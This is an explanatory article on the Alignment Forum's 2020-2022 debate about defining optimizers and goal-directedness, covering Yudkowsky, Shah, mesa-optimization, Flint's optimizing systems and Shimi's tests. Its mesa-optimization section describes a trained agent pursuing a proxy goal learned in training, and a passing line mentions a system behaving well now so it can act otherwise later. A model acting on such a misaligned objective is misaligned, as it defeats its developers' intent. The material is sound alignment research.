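# What counts as an optimizer or an agent: the Alignment Forum debate of 2020 to 2022

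## Why was it hard to say what an optimizer is?

In writing about AI safety, an optimizer is, loosely, anything that steers towards outcomes that rank high by some standard. The related terms "agent" and "goal-directed system" mean something that pursues a goal. Almost any definition of an optimizer would include a chess program and exclude a rock, but many things are harder to classify. From 2020 to 2022, writers on the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to make AI systems do what people intend, tried to define these terms precisely. Alex Flint proposed a definition of an optimizing system in June 2020. Adam Shimi and several collaborators worked on goal-directedness, and others argued over whether a trained model must run an internal search to count as an optimizer.

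People on the forum wanted definitions of "optimizer" and "agent" because arguments about dangerous AI depended on these words. A typical argument is that advanced AI systems will pursue goals, that those goals will probably differ a little from what the makers wanted, and that a very capable system with a slightly wrong goal can do enormous harm. Whether this applies to a particular system depends on what "pursue a goal" means, and people on the forum meant different things by it. The question is still open. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, treats a precise definition of an AI system's goals as something mathematics has yet to supply.

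The forum's writers already had a numerical measure from 2008, the utility functions of decision theory, and a 2019 paper about what goes on inside trained models.

### Hitting a small target

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) to measure optimization by the size of the target that a process hits. The measure needs a preference ordering, which is a ranking of the possible outcomes from worst to best, and some way of measuring the space of outcomes, in the simplest case by counting them. Take the outcome that actually happened, count all the outcomes that rank at least as high, and divide by the total. Since the fractions get very small, Yudkowsky took a logarithm:

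$$\text{optimization power} = -\log_2 \frac{\text{number of outcomes ranked at least as high as the actual one}}{\text{number of possible outcomes}}$$

The amount of optimization can be measured in bits, where each extra bit means that half as many possible outcomes are at least as good as the one achieved. Suppose ten coins lie on a table and someone wants as many heads as possible. If all ten show heads, only 1 of the 1,024 possible arrangements is as good, which gives 10 bits. With nine heads, 11 arrangements are at least as good, which gives about 6.5 bits. Five heads gives about 0.7 bits, and is roughly what tossing the coins would achieve.

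One commenter on the post objected that the number doesn't account for effort, so a process that stumbles on a good outcome after a billion attempts scores the same as one that gets there immediately. Another disputed Yudkowsky's claim that a highly improbable outcome is strong evidence of an optimizer, arguing that if any optimizer in the area would have achieved at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against there being one.

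Yudkowsky himself raised a deeper difficulty, which is where the ranking comes from. A coin flipped 30 times gives some random-looking string, and one can always suppose that a mind wanted exactly that string and credit that mind with 30 bits of optimization. Yudkowsky's answer was to call something an optimizer only when stating what it wants and how powerful it is shortens the total description of what one will observe, and when no better description leaves out wants. A coin that always lands heads fails this test because "it always lands heads" describes it better than any account of what it wants. These conditions determine when an observer should take what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, which means predicting a system by assuming it rationally pursues its desires given its beliefs. But they also make optimization depend partly on the observer. Yudkowsky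 accepted this, since a sufficiently powerful mind could predict a human being from the motion of their parts, without taking the stance.

Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2018 to a family of definitions in which he included Yudkowsky's. In their simple form, a system optimizes a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or did something random. Filan's counterexample, which he got from the researcher Abram Demski, was a bottle cap. The cap would count as an optimizer because water stays in the bottle far more reliably with it on, but it is only a rigid object that someone designed to keep water in.

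Filan granted that Yudkowsky's extra conditions rule out the cap, because "rigid object of a certain shape" is the shorter description. So he added a second case, his own liver, which is complicated and hard to describe. Without it he could not stay alive or earn money, so his bank balance would be much lower. Given how the rest of his body works, it is also hard to think of anything the liver could do that would raise the balance much further. Yet nobody thinks the liver is optimizing his bank balance. One commenter suggested that the simple test perhaps picks out whatever lies downstream of a real optimizer, since a designer produced the cap and evolution produced the liver. Filan replied that the liver would then lie downstream of an optimizer for his income, which is also wrong. Flint later offered answers to both cases.

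Filan's *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* points out that the test also fails in the other direction. In a Frankfurt case, which philosophers use in debates about free will, a person does something by her own choice, but a device would have made her do it if she had wavered. She could not have done otherwise, but she still seems responsible. Similarly, suppose a route planner has an equally good planner on standby. If the first planner is removed, the traveler arrives just as soon, so by the simple test it wasn't optimizing anything, even though it planned the whole route.

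Filan wanted a definition that someone could check against a program's code before running it, because programmers who train a neural network might get an optimizer without realizing it. A definition that depends on the observer being unable to predict the system doesn't work for this purpose, since anyone who has the code can compute what the system will do.

### Maximizing a utility function

Decision theory seemed to offer a firmer answer. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and an agent maximizes expected utility if it picks the option whose average utility, weighted by probability, is highest. Coherence arguments are meant to show that sensible agents must behave this way. For example, someone who will pay a penny each time to trade a banana for an apple, the apple for a cherry and the cherry for a banana can end up with the same fruit and three cents less. The best-known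 formal result is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that an agent whose choices among gambles obey a few consistency axioms acts as though it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. Many people concluded that we should model a superintelligent system as an expected utility maximizer, because humans could not spot any inconsistency in its behavior, and that expected utility maximizers are dangerous.

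Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, showed how little the middle step contains in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). Take any policy at all, meaning a rule that gives an action for every possible history of events so far, and define

$$U(h,a) = 1 \text{ if the policy takes action } a \text{ after history } h, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Any policy maximizes some utility function, such as one that gives the maximum score of 1 at every step where the agent does what the policy says. Shah's examples were a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A", and an agent that follows a list of randomly generated actions. None of them seems to want anything, yet they all maximize expected utility, and there is no particular way to exploit them.

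Shah pointed to an earlier use of the trick in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). Jan Leike and colleagues wanted to prove that a suitable reward function exists whenever acceptable behavior is possible, so they imagined rewarding an agent if and only if its history belongs to the set of acceptable ones. Shah's version has a small flaw. If the process can end, an agent might do better by departing from the policy once to keep running and collect more 1s. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) contains a proof that avoids this flaw for Markov decision processes, the standard model of an agent that moves between states by choosing actions. The proof assigns a reward of 0 to every action the policy might take and −1 to every other action. The policy never receives a negative reward, so it is optimal, and if it always takes the same action in the same state, it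 is the only optimal policy.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem still holds, but what it implies about behavior depends on what counts as an outcome. If the fruit trader cares only about the fruit and money in hand at the end, trading in a circle is a loss. If outcomes are whole histories, the trader may like trading in circles, and no behavior can prove otherwise. Anyone who argues from coherence that AI systems will be dangerous therefore has to argue separately that these systems will care about how the world ends up.

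Training usually rewards results, so it would weed out a preference for going in circles. Shah had already agreed that nobody would build a superintelligent twitching robot, but he argued that this is a claim about how people build agents and doesn't follow from any theorem. In 2021, Katja Grace argued for the weaker thesis stated in the title of her AI Impacts reply, *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. Such a force may well exist, but it doesn't help with a definition, because "maximizes some utility function" is still true of everything.

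Shah made an exception for systems that explicitly represent the utility function they maximize. He expected these systems to behave in a goal-directed way most of the time, because a utility function that fits inside the system must be fairly simple.

### Search inside the model

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines a system as an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" of possible outputs, plans, policies or similar things for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". A bottle cap is not an optimizer under this definition because it runs no algorithm. The optimizer is the person who searched through possible designs for one that would keep water in the bottle.

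Machine learning can involve two optimizers in this sense. Programmers choose a score, and a training process such as gradient descent adjusts a neural network's parameters bit by bit to improve it. That process is a search. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer, and they call the score the base objective. If the network it finds also searches, through plans for example, they call the network a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is meant to be the opposite of "meta", one level down instead of up). The standard it uses to choose among plans is its mesa-objective. Programmers don't write this standard, so it is whatever happened to do well in training.

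"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of an agent trained to find its way through mazes. The base objective is 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training happens to be red. If the trained network works by considering routes and taking one that ends at something red, its mesa-objective is to reach red things. This earns the maximum score in the training mazes. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent would still navigate competently, but to a red object instead of a door. Inner alignment is the problem of making the mesa-objective match the base objective. Outer alignment is the problem of making the base objective match what the programmers want.

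Vladimir Mikulik, one of the paper's five authors, added in *Utility ≠ Reward* (2019) that an agent in the new maze might also just break, twitching or walking into walls, which is a different failure from pursuing the wrong thing well. He summarized the whole framework by saying that "optimized" and "optimizing" are different properties. Evolution optimized humans for replication, but humans don't optimize for it themselves, or they would be much more eager to donate sperm and eggs.

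Evan Hubinger explained on AXRP (2021), a podcast that Filan hosts, why the definition should depend on what happens inside a model. Suppose two models behave identically in every training maze, but one searches for routes that satisfy an internal objective, while the other is a bundle of heuristics, rules of thumb that happen to work in those mazes. They may still act quite differently somewhere new, and that is where the danger is. Filan objected that gradient descent selects on behavior, and that researchers could say very little about the internals of networks, so behavior might be easier to predict. Hubinger agreed that gradient descent selects on behavior. But when two models behave alike in training, the training process's inductive biases determine which one it produces. These biases are its tendency to find some kinds of program over others that score equally well. To judge how likely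 they are to produce an optimizer, researchers need to know what an optimizer looks like internally, and in particular how simple it is.

The 2019 paper has a toy model of this sort. It counts optimization in bits, much as Yudkowsky had. The base optimizer has *P* bits to spend on an environment with *N* different kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. It can spend *f*(*x*) of them on building a network that performs *x* bits of search whenever it runs, and spread the rest over the *N* situations as ready-made heuristics. Each situation then gets

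$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

bits in total. To put invented numbers on it, let *P* be 1,000 and let each bit of search cost 20. With 10 situations, heuristics alone give each one 100 bits, while spending everything on search gives 50, so training should favor heuristics. With 100 situations the heuristics are down to 10 bits each and search still gives 50. Varied environments therefore favor mesa-optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model makes many questionable assumptions, but one cannot even set it up without treating search as a distinct thing that a network may or may not contain.

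They were less sure that search was the right criterion. They worried about systems that push coherently towards something unsafe, and noted that search might be neither necessary nor sufficient for that. Critics on the forum later raised the same doubt.

### Behavior or structure

Yudkowsky's measure and "maximizes a utility function" are both behavioral definitions, which refer only to what a system does or would do. The 2019 definition is structural, because it refers to the computation inside the system. Hubinger and colleagues also kept the notion of a behavioral objective, the goal an ideal observer would infer from a system's actions. They conceded that even a brick has one, the empty goal of doing whatever bricks do, and cited Leike and colleagues for the construction. Still, a behavioral objective can be informative. Hubinger's example on AXRP was OpenAI Five, which played the video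 game Dota 2 at a roughly professional level. It clearly behaved as if it was trying to win, but Hubinger guessed that inside it was mostly a "grab bag of heuristics" with no coherent objective, which would mean it was not a mesa-optimizer.

The behavioral and internal approaches are still rivals, and both have problems. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) examines a recent behavioral measure under which a mouse in a maze is goal-directed towards cheese to the extent that assuming "it is optimizing for cheese" predicts its moves well. Without the cheese, every path is equally good, so aimless wandering looks the same as pursuit. Behavioral methods and methods that look for goals in a model's internal states also both have trouble distinguishing a goal from a slightly more specific one, such as winning a tennis match from winning it by a certain margin.

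The choice between a structural and a behavioral definition determines which systems the arguments about risk cover. Under the structural definition, the inner alignment problem arises for the maze agent that plans its way to red things, but not for a bundle of heuristics that also reaches them, however much harm that does. Hubinger acknowledged in the interview that this definition leaves out some models worth worrying about. A behavioral definition covers both agents, but it needs some way to exclude bottle caps and twitching robots.

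The choice of definition also determines how a researcher would check whether a trained model is an optimizer. If the definition is behavioral, they can put the agent in a maze with blue doors and watch what it does. A structural definition requires them to look inside the network and find the candidates, the score and the step that chooses between them, which hardly anyone could do in 2021. When asked how often trained networks are mesa-optimizers, Hubinger said he had no idea, though he guessed that most were not.

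A part of a system that looks like an objective can also be misleading. Filan described a badly written maze program in which a variable called "my_utility" holds the length of the path and a function called "my_maximizer" minimizes it, so the program finds the shortest route. Hubinger said that the program's real objective is the negative of the labeled one, and that a researcher whose tools showed the names but not the workings would get the goal backwards.

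## What is an optimizing system on Alex Flint's definition, and where does it fail?

Alex Flint suggested asking whether a whole physical system is optimizing, rather than whether one object in it is an optimizer. The second question is awkward for Filan's bottle cap and liver. In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move towards a small set of configurations (the target configuration set) from anywhere in a larger set (the basin of attraction), even if something disturbs it on the way. A configuration is an arrangement of everything in the system, which has to include both whatever causes the changes and whatever it changes.

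One of Flint's examples is a sealed chamber containing a building crew, food, materials and a blueprint. Wherever the materials lie at the start, the chamber will probably end up containing a house that matches the blueprint. If someone removes a wall, the crew will put it back. But if someone scrambles all the atoms in the chamber, no crew will be left to build the house. Every basin has an edge like this. Flint says that a system pushed over the edge "dies", and he describes an existential catastrophe as life on Earth being pushed out of its basin.

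Like Yudkowsky's measure, Flint's definition is behavioral, but it depends on whether the system would still reach its target after being disturbed rather than on how improbable the outcome is.

### The square-root program

Flint's main example from computing is a program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent. It minimizes (x² − 2)², which is zero when x is √2 or −√2 and positive everywhere else. The slope of this function is 4x(x² − 2), and at each step the program subtracts a thousandth of the slope from its current estimate:

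$$x_{\text{new}} = x - 0.001 \times 4x(x^2-2)$$

If the first estimate is 1.0, the slope is −4 and the next estimate is 1.004. The estimate rises slowly, and near √2 each step removes about 1.6 percent of the remaining error. The program stops when the slope is within 0.00000001 of zero.

Suppose someone pauses the program halfway and overwrites the estimate with 10. The next steps bring it to 6.08, then 5.23, then 4.70, and eventually to √2. Few programs can recover like this. If someone overwrites a variable while a web server is handling a request, the server will probably crash or send back the wrong response. Flint wrote that the square-root program would give exactly the same answer as if nobody had touched it, but he conceded in the comments that this was too strong. With this stopping rule, an estimate that comes down to √2 and one that climbs up to it can finish about a billionth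 apart.

Flint also took the basin of attraction to include every number that the computer can store, and it is much smaller than that. The update rule is the same as multiplying x by (1.008 − 0.004x²), which makes it easy to work out where each start leads:

| Starting estimate | What happens |
|---|---|
| Between 0 and about 15.87 | Reaches √2 |
| Between about −15.87 and 0 | Reaches −√2 |
| 0 | Stays at 0, where the slope is zero |
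| Size between about 15.87 and 22.4 | Jumps across zero at least once, and can end at either root |
| Size above about 22.4 | Overshoots by more each time |

A start of 25, for example, leads to −37.3, then 170, then about −19,500, until the number is too large to store. (Strictly, the program also stops at once if the estimate is within about a billionth of zero, because the slope there is already tiny.)

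The definition allows a basin to be finite. Suppose someone overwrites the estimate with −3, so that the program ends at −√2. If the target configuration set contains only √2, the change pushed the system out of its basin, but if the set contains both roots, the system recovered. The definition doesn't determine which description is right, and many of the objections to it depend on choices of this kind.

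### Robustness, duality and retargetability

Robustness, one of three ways Flint proposed to compare optimizing systems, is how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb and how large they can be. A ball in a valley is an optimizing system because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere in the valley, even if shoved. It is not very robust, though, since a barrier across the slope or reshaping the ball into a cube will stop it. Adding a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust, because the robot can lift the ball over the barrier. Flint concluded that optimization comes in degrees, with the lone ball near the weak end.

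The robot also introduces new weaknesses, since flipping one bit in its code might disable it. This is typical of systems with high duality, which divide cleanly into an engine that does the optimizing and an object that it optimizes. They tend to survive interference with the object but not with the engine. A system is retargetable if a microscopic change can give it a different target and leave it just as robust. Someone could alter a few memory cells to make the robot take the ball to the highest point instead of the lowest, but no such change would make a lone ball roll somewhere else. Flint thought retargetability might come close to what people mean by an agent, because it lets someone substitute their own goal.

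A tree scores differently on these measures. Flint imagines one growing in a sealed cube of soil and air, 100 meters on each side. The target configurations are those with a fully grown tree, a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange the same atoms. Most arrangements are just gas. The system can reach the target from a seed, a sapling or even a stump, since a tree cut at the base can sprout a new trunk. This makes it very robust, but it has almost no duality. To retarget it, say towards leaves of another shape, someone would have to edit the DNA in all its cells at once.

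Flint did not count billiard balls bouncing around a table as an optimizing system. Moving one ball changes where they all come to rest, so he saw no target that they still reach after a disturbance. This seems inconsistent with how he treats a growing tree. Cutting off a branch also changes the tree's final shape, but he still counts the tree because its target set includes every fully grown shape. The table's target set could likewise be every arrangement in which all the balls are at rest. These arrangements are a tiny share of all combinations of positions and speeds, and friction brings the balls to one of them from any starting point, however often someone nudges a ball. Flint requires only that a target set be small, so to exclude the table he would need another rule about which sets can be targets.

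His other negative example, a satellite, has a similar problem. A satellite that is pushed stays in its new orbit instead of returning to the old one. But one commenter relayed a colleague's point that drag slowly brings satellites down, so if the target is "scorched junk on the ground", a satellite is like a ball in a valley.

The bottle cap is easier to exclude. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin, and a molecule that someone moves outside has no tendency to go back. Another commenter imagined a highly capable AI that wants to keep a chess set in a certain position for as long as possible, but stops caring once something disturbs it. That AI would fail the test for the same reason as the cap, which is a drawback of the definition.

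### Why Flint dropped the question of which part is the optimizer

In Filan's liver example, Flint takes the system to be the person together with the whole economy. It is an optimizing system because people who want money can overcome many obstacles to getting it. Filan had asked about only one part of that system, the liver, and Flint argued that questions about a single part don't generally have answers. He compared them to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. Similarly, a car would stop without its fuel pump, but that doesn't make the pump the "engine of locomotion".

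Flint's best evidence is the tree growing in a sealed cube. Natural selection explains why trees exist, but it isn't in the cube making this one grow. The tree's DNA is in the cube, but it can't do anything without the rest of the cell and the roots and leaves that bring in water and energy. Flint concluded that "optimizer" is a useful word for some systems, but that we shouldn't expect the question "is X an optimizer?" always to have an answer.

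Filan objected that a liver is clearly an optimizer, because it reliably does its jobs in the body, though not an optimizer of its owner's income. Flint's approach doesn't count the liver as an optimizer of income, but it doesn't count it as an optimizer of its jobs in the body either.

This matters for AI safety because people usually want to know about one part of a system, such as a trained model, rather than the model plus its users and the power grid. Duality doesn't reliably identify that part. A commenter pointed out, and Flint agreed, that a well-built AI would keep working if it lost a server or had a small bug in its code, so its engine wouldn't be fragile the way Flint's robot is. Rohin Shah suggested asking whether adding an object to an environment turns the environment into an optimizing system. He used this test to restate mesa-optimization, but noticed that accounting software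 would pass it when the software has a human user.

### Solvers without steps and goals without an end

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected that the definition requires a system to start outside the target set and move into it over time. But a program could find the minimum of a function in one go, by working out a formula for the slope and solving for where it is zero. With Flint's own function, this means solving 4x(x² − 2) = 0, which gives 0, √2 and −√2, and then picking a root where the function is lowest. This program solves the same problem as gradient descent, but if someone overwrites the answer just before the program prints it, nothing corrects the mistake.

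Flint asked whether the objection was just that it's inelegant to be unable to detect optimization at a single moment. Wentworth said it was more fundamental. The problem "find the x that makes f(x) largest" doesn't mention time, so it would be surprising if solving it had to involve approaching the answer gradually. A system could also try many options in parallel and keep the best. When a direct solver does contain an iterative step, such as computing the square root in the quadratic formula, that step is aimed at a subproblem. Wentworth thought much of reasoning might work like this. If so, an AI could contain many optimizing systems in Flint's sense, and aligning each of them would not necessarily align the whole AI.

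Another commenter proposed calling the timeless kind a "maximizer" and keeping "optimizer" for things that improve step by step. That would settle the vocabulary, but a system that finds harmful plans is no safer if it finds them directly instead of gradually.

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, raised two cases. In the first, which came from Ramana Kumar, someone puts a big black hole in the middle of a galaxy. Ngo asked whether the galaxy then becomes a system that optimizes for a big black hole. Flint said it does, and that the case was much like the ball rolling downhill. He took this as a sign that his definition was not yet a good account of agency.

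Ngo's other case was a person who wants to travel as fast as possible. This person would not stop trying in any set of states, so there is no target set. Ngo suggested replacing the target set with a utility function and looking for a robust tendency for utility to rise. Flint worried that every system would then count, since one can always invent a ranking that fits what a system does, the same problem Shah had found with utility maximization. Ngo doubted this, and gave the example of a universe that contains only a rock in a box. Nothing happens there, and if someone moves the rock, nothing happens afterward. The only utility function that fits gives every state the same value, and that function is easy to rule out. Flint came to think that a version with rankings was possible, provided that someone could define a degree of optimization that is zero for the rock.

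Ngo also thought disturbances were hard to measure. Flicking a switch is a tiny physical change, but it can turn off a powerful AI. To say which disturbances are small in the relevant sense, one may already need to know which part of the system is optimizing, the question Flint had dropped. Ngo preferred to define optimization by the computation inside a system, even if the definition was vague at first.

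The size of the basin is just as hard to define. One commenter imagined adding variables to the description of any system, all of which go to zero after each step. This makes the basin arbitrarily large while the target set stays the same size, so the system looks like an extremely powerful optimizer. A more realistic case is a program that keeps setting a variable to 0. It picks out one value in 256 if the variable has 8 bits and one in about 18 quintillion if it has 64, though the task is no harder. The commenter suggested always using the simplest description, but admitted that observers could still disagree about which is simplest.

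### Kosoy's review

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, reviewed the essay for the *2020 Review*, in which members of the forum LessWrong looked back at that year's posts. She pointed out, as Flint had himself, that an optimizing system is what dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how things change over time, calls a system with an attractor. She added that "despite perturbations" is redundant, because a system that is still in its basin after a push will by definition still head for the target. She is right about any single push. Robustness therefore describes how far the basin extends and in which directions, and is not a further condition that a system has to meet.

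Her main criticism was that the definition misses what makes AI dangerous. In her view, agency is optimization plus learning, so an agent can steer many different universes towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. She argued that if we ignore learning and worry about optimizing systems in general, we have to group AI with pandemics and runaway global warming, even though these risks need quite different solutions. Both would count as optimizing systems because bacteria spread and a warming planet can keep getting warmer.

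Flint's framework can partly describe learning. A robot that copes with many unfamiliar valleys has a very wide basin, in which each valley is a different starting configuration. But the definition sets no minimum width, and it doesn't distinguish a system that finds out which valley it is in from one that happens to work in all of them. Kosoy also noted that Flint placed optimizing systems between AI systems in general and goal-directed agents, but that his example of one that isn't an agent was a tree. She asked for an example of an AI that is an optimizing system but not an agent. Her criticism seems fair when applied to the essay's claims about AI risk, and Flint had already conceded much of it in his answer about the black hole. It is a weaker objection to the definition as an account of optimization alone.

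### A precise version in the Game of Life

Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar, then at DeepMind, tried to make Flint's measures exact in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021). The Game of Life is a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbors are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. One pattern, the glider, is a group of five live cells that travels diagonally across the grid. Another, the eater, can destroy an approaching glider and then return to its original shape.

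The grid has no built-in border between an agent and its environment, so Krakovna and Kumar drew one by hand. They took a pattern *p* as the would-be agent and pasted it into a context *c*, which is everything else on the board. They wrote the resulting board as *c*(*p*). If *P* is a set of target boards and *C* is a set of contexts, then

$$p \text{ is robust for } P \text{ within } C \text{ if, for every } c \text{ in } C, \text{ the board } c(p) \text{ eventually reaches } P.$$

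The basin of attraction is the largest set *C* for which this holds. An eater is robust for "nothing on the board but the eater" within contexts that contain only gliders heading towards it. It corresponds to Flint's ball in a valley. A glider is like the satellite, since it won't return to its old path after a collision redirects it. A block, a square of four live cells that doesn't change on its own, is like the bottle cap. A context can include a glider that will hit the pattern later, so disturbances in this setup don't require outside intervention.

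A pattern is retargetable if a small change makes it robust for a different target within the same contexts. For example, a glider gun, which fires a stream of gliders, can be rotated to fire into any quarter of the board. A pattern that works as a computer can be retargeted by changing its input. But a stray glider that hits the input will also change the target, so Krakovna and Kumar suspected that being easy to retarget makes a system less robust.

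Their version also had the problem of trivial cases. They first counted the empty board as an optimizing system, because a few stray live cells placed on it soon die out. They withdrew the example after realizing that the same is true of the empty space around any finite pattern, so every finite pattern would qualify. A system looks more like an optimizer if *C* is large and *P* is small, but they could not decide how to measure size. They considered counting boards, counting live cells, and measuring the length of the shortest program that describes the set.

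### Entropy

The Game of Life also differs from physics in a way that helps Flint's definition. A board with one live cell and an empty board are both empty at the next step, so different pasts can lead to exactly the same future. As far as we know, the microscopic laws of physics don't allow this.

Flint had considered one problem that entropy, roughly the number of microscopic arrangements compatible with what we see, poses for his definition. Any sealed system eventually runs out of power and decays into a uniform gas, so no tree or building crew stays at its target forever. He proposed assuming an outside source of power, or asking only about what happens before some time limit. A commenter raised a harder problem, using the example of a mushroom growing from spores in a closed container. Growth gives off heat, and there are more ways to arrange the atoms of a grown mushroom and its warm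 surroundings than those of the original soil and spores. The target set is therefore larger than the starting set, and a time limit doesn't change that.

Another commenter asked about a metal bar that is hotter at one end. Its temperature evens out from almost any starting pattern, and does so again if someone reheats one end, so it seems to be an optimizing system. It also seems more robust than an AI, which might fail if it lost one small component. Flint had said that the universe is not an optimizing system, or is at most a very weak one, because nearly all possible arrangements of its matter are already close to maximum entropy. The same argument would nearly exclude the bar if we count arrangements of atoms. But if we count temperature patterns, the target is one pattern out of very many, so the argument does not exclude the bar.

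Daniel C, in *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* (2025), explains that because the microscopic laws are reversible, two different starting states can never lead to the same final state. A closed system therefore can't go from many possible states to few, but part of it can if the rest spreads over more states. When a ball settles at the bottom of a valley, the information about where it started remains in the slightly warmer air and soil. So Flint can study a closed system, as he wanted to, only if his target set describes a part of it, such as the ball's position.

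According to Daniel C, an agent can reduce the entropy of something in three ways. It can release heat into the surroundings, as the building crew does. It can also measure the thing and store the result, like Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that sorts gas molecules by opening and closing a tiny door. The gas becomes more orderly, but the demon's memory fills up with a record of where the molecules were. Finally, the agent can use information that it already has. Suppose a coin is equally likely to show heads or tails, and the agent has a note of which it is. The entropy of the agent and the coin together is

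$$H(\text{agent}) + H(\text{coin}) - I(\text{agent};\text{coin}) = 1 + 1 - 1 = 1 \text{ bit},$$

where *I* is the information that they share. If the agent turns the coin over whenever the note says tails, the coin always ends up heads. Its entropy falls to 0, the note no longer tells us anything about the coin, and the total is 1 + 0 − 0, which is still 1 bit.

These entropies normally depend on the probabilities that an observer assigns. Daniel C prefers algorithmic entropy, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of the state, because it is a property of the state itself and varies only slightly with the choice of computer. This would make the amount of optimization depend less on the observer. Someone would still have to choose which part of the world to measure, and the speeds of the balls on a billiard table would be as valid a choice as the position of a ball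 in a valley.

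## What makes a system goal-directed, according to Adam Shimi and collaborators?

Flint's definition includes trees and balls in valleys, which pursue goals only in a loose sense, if at all. Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, studied a narrower property called goal-directedness, which Rohin Shah had written about in 2018 but not defined. Shah wanted to know whether advanced AI systems have to be goal-directed to be competitive, and whether less goal-directed ones would be safer. LessWrong's *Goal-Directedness*, an index of posts on the subject, lists ten that Shimi wrote alone between February 2020 and August 2021. Its editors still describe the property as "in need of formalization".

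### Shimi's argument from behavior

In June 2020 Shimi argued that goal-directedness depends on a system's behavior, not its structure. Shimi reasoned that whether a system is safe or competitive depends only on what it does. If goal-directedness is supposed to predict these things, two systems that behave identically in every environment must be equally goal-directed, even if one is a giant lookup table and the other has a little person inside. Researchers can't observe a system in every environment, so in practice they would still have to read its code, but they would do so to predict its behavior rather than to locate a goal inside it.

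One commenter compared goal-directedness to anger. Knowing that someone is angry helps us predict whether they will throw a punch, but anger is an internal state, and people can fake it. Two equally angry people can also differ in how dangerous they are, for example because one is tired and goes to bed. Shimi conceded that his argument probably failed, but still thought that identical behavior should mean identical goal-directedness. The commenter replied that two generally intelligent systems could hardly behave identically in every situation unless they thought in much the same way, and that the lookup table was therefore too far-fetched to shape the concept.

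Another commenter objected that goals may cause behavior rather than summarize it. An infection helps predict a thermometer's reading, and the thermometer responds only to temperature, but that doesn't mean we should define infections by temperature. I think this objection correctly identifies the mistake.

### Five tests

In January 2021 Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman published a literature review that collected intuitions about goal-directedness and turned them into five tests for any definition. They did not endorse every intuition, but thought a definition should respect each one or explain why it is wrong.

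The first test of a definition is whether it restricts what counts as a goal. Any behavior maximizes some utility function, so a definition that allows every utility function as a goal would count every system as goal-directed.

The second is explainability. The more goal-directed a system is, the more an explanation in terms of goals should improve on a mechanical one. For example, a player who knows that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo is trying to win can predict that it will beat them, even without being able to predict its moves.

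Goal-directed systems should also generalize, meaning they adapt when circumstances change. Psychologists have long contrasted goal-directed behavior with habit, which is quick and takes little effort but is inflexible. The reviewers found nobody who denied the link between goal-directedness and generalization.

Far-sightedness, the fourth test, comes almost entirely from writing on AI safety. A psychologist would call a mouse goal-directed even if it cared only about its next bite of cheese, but many arguments about AI risk depend on a system that plans far ahead, such as one that behaves well now so that it can do something else later.

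The last test concerns competence, which the review splits into ideal accomplishment and efficiency. Ideal accomplishment is how far a system can get towards its goal, such as the range of opponents a chess player can beat. Efficiency is how quickly it gets there, such as the number of moves it needs. A goal-directed system should need only a minimum of ideal accomplishment, because a weak player can want to win as much as a strong one, but more goal-directed systems should be more efficient. Weak players are usually inefficient too, so the split works only if efficiency is judged relative to the player's beliefs about the game. A possible counterexample in the review is Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which picks at random from the top few percent of actions instead of taking the best one. This makes it less efficient by design, but it may still reach its goal.

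### Four definitions

The review applied these tests to four proposals. On the reviewers' reading of Dennett's intentional stance, a system is goal-directed if we can predict its behavior better by treating it as having beliefs and desires than by using physics or knowledge of its design. But "better" is vague, and people adopt the stance very easily. Users of ELIZA, for example, became emotionally attached to it, though it was a simple program that turned their sentences into questions.

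Forum member Ronny suggested a more exact version, in which a system is goal-directed if it is most efficiently described as maximizing a certain utility function. Shah's twitching robot is not goal-directed under this version, because a utility function that rewards each twitch is about as long as a list of the twitches.

Richard Ngo's proposal has six criteria, each a matter of degree:

- Self-awareness: the system understands that it is part of the world and affects it.
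- Planning: it considers many possible sequences of actions, including long ones.
- Consequentialism: it judges plans by the value of their outcomes.
- Scale: its choices take account of effects that are far away or far in the future.
- Coherence: the whole system works towards the plan it judged best.
- Flexibility: it changes its plans when circumstances change.

Vanessa Kosoy's definition is entirely mathematical. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least *g* if there is some goal for which the following holds for every policy π′:

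$$\text{if } \mathbb{E}_{\zeta\pi'}[U] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\zeta\pi}[U], \text{ then } K(\pi') \ge D_{KL}(\zeta_0\,\|\,\zeta) + K(U) + g$$

The goal consists of a utility function *U* and a prior ζ, which assigns a probability to each way the world might be. The left-hand condition holds for policies π′ whose expected utility is at least as high as that of π. *K* is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. ζ₀ is the Solomonoff prior, which assigns higher probability to worlds that shorter programs can generate, and *D*<sub>KL</sub> measures in bits how far ζ departs from it. So any policy that does at least as well as π must take at least *g* more bits to describe than the goal does. If the goal takes 300 bits to describe and no policy shorter than 1,000 bits does as well as π, then *g* is 700.

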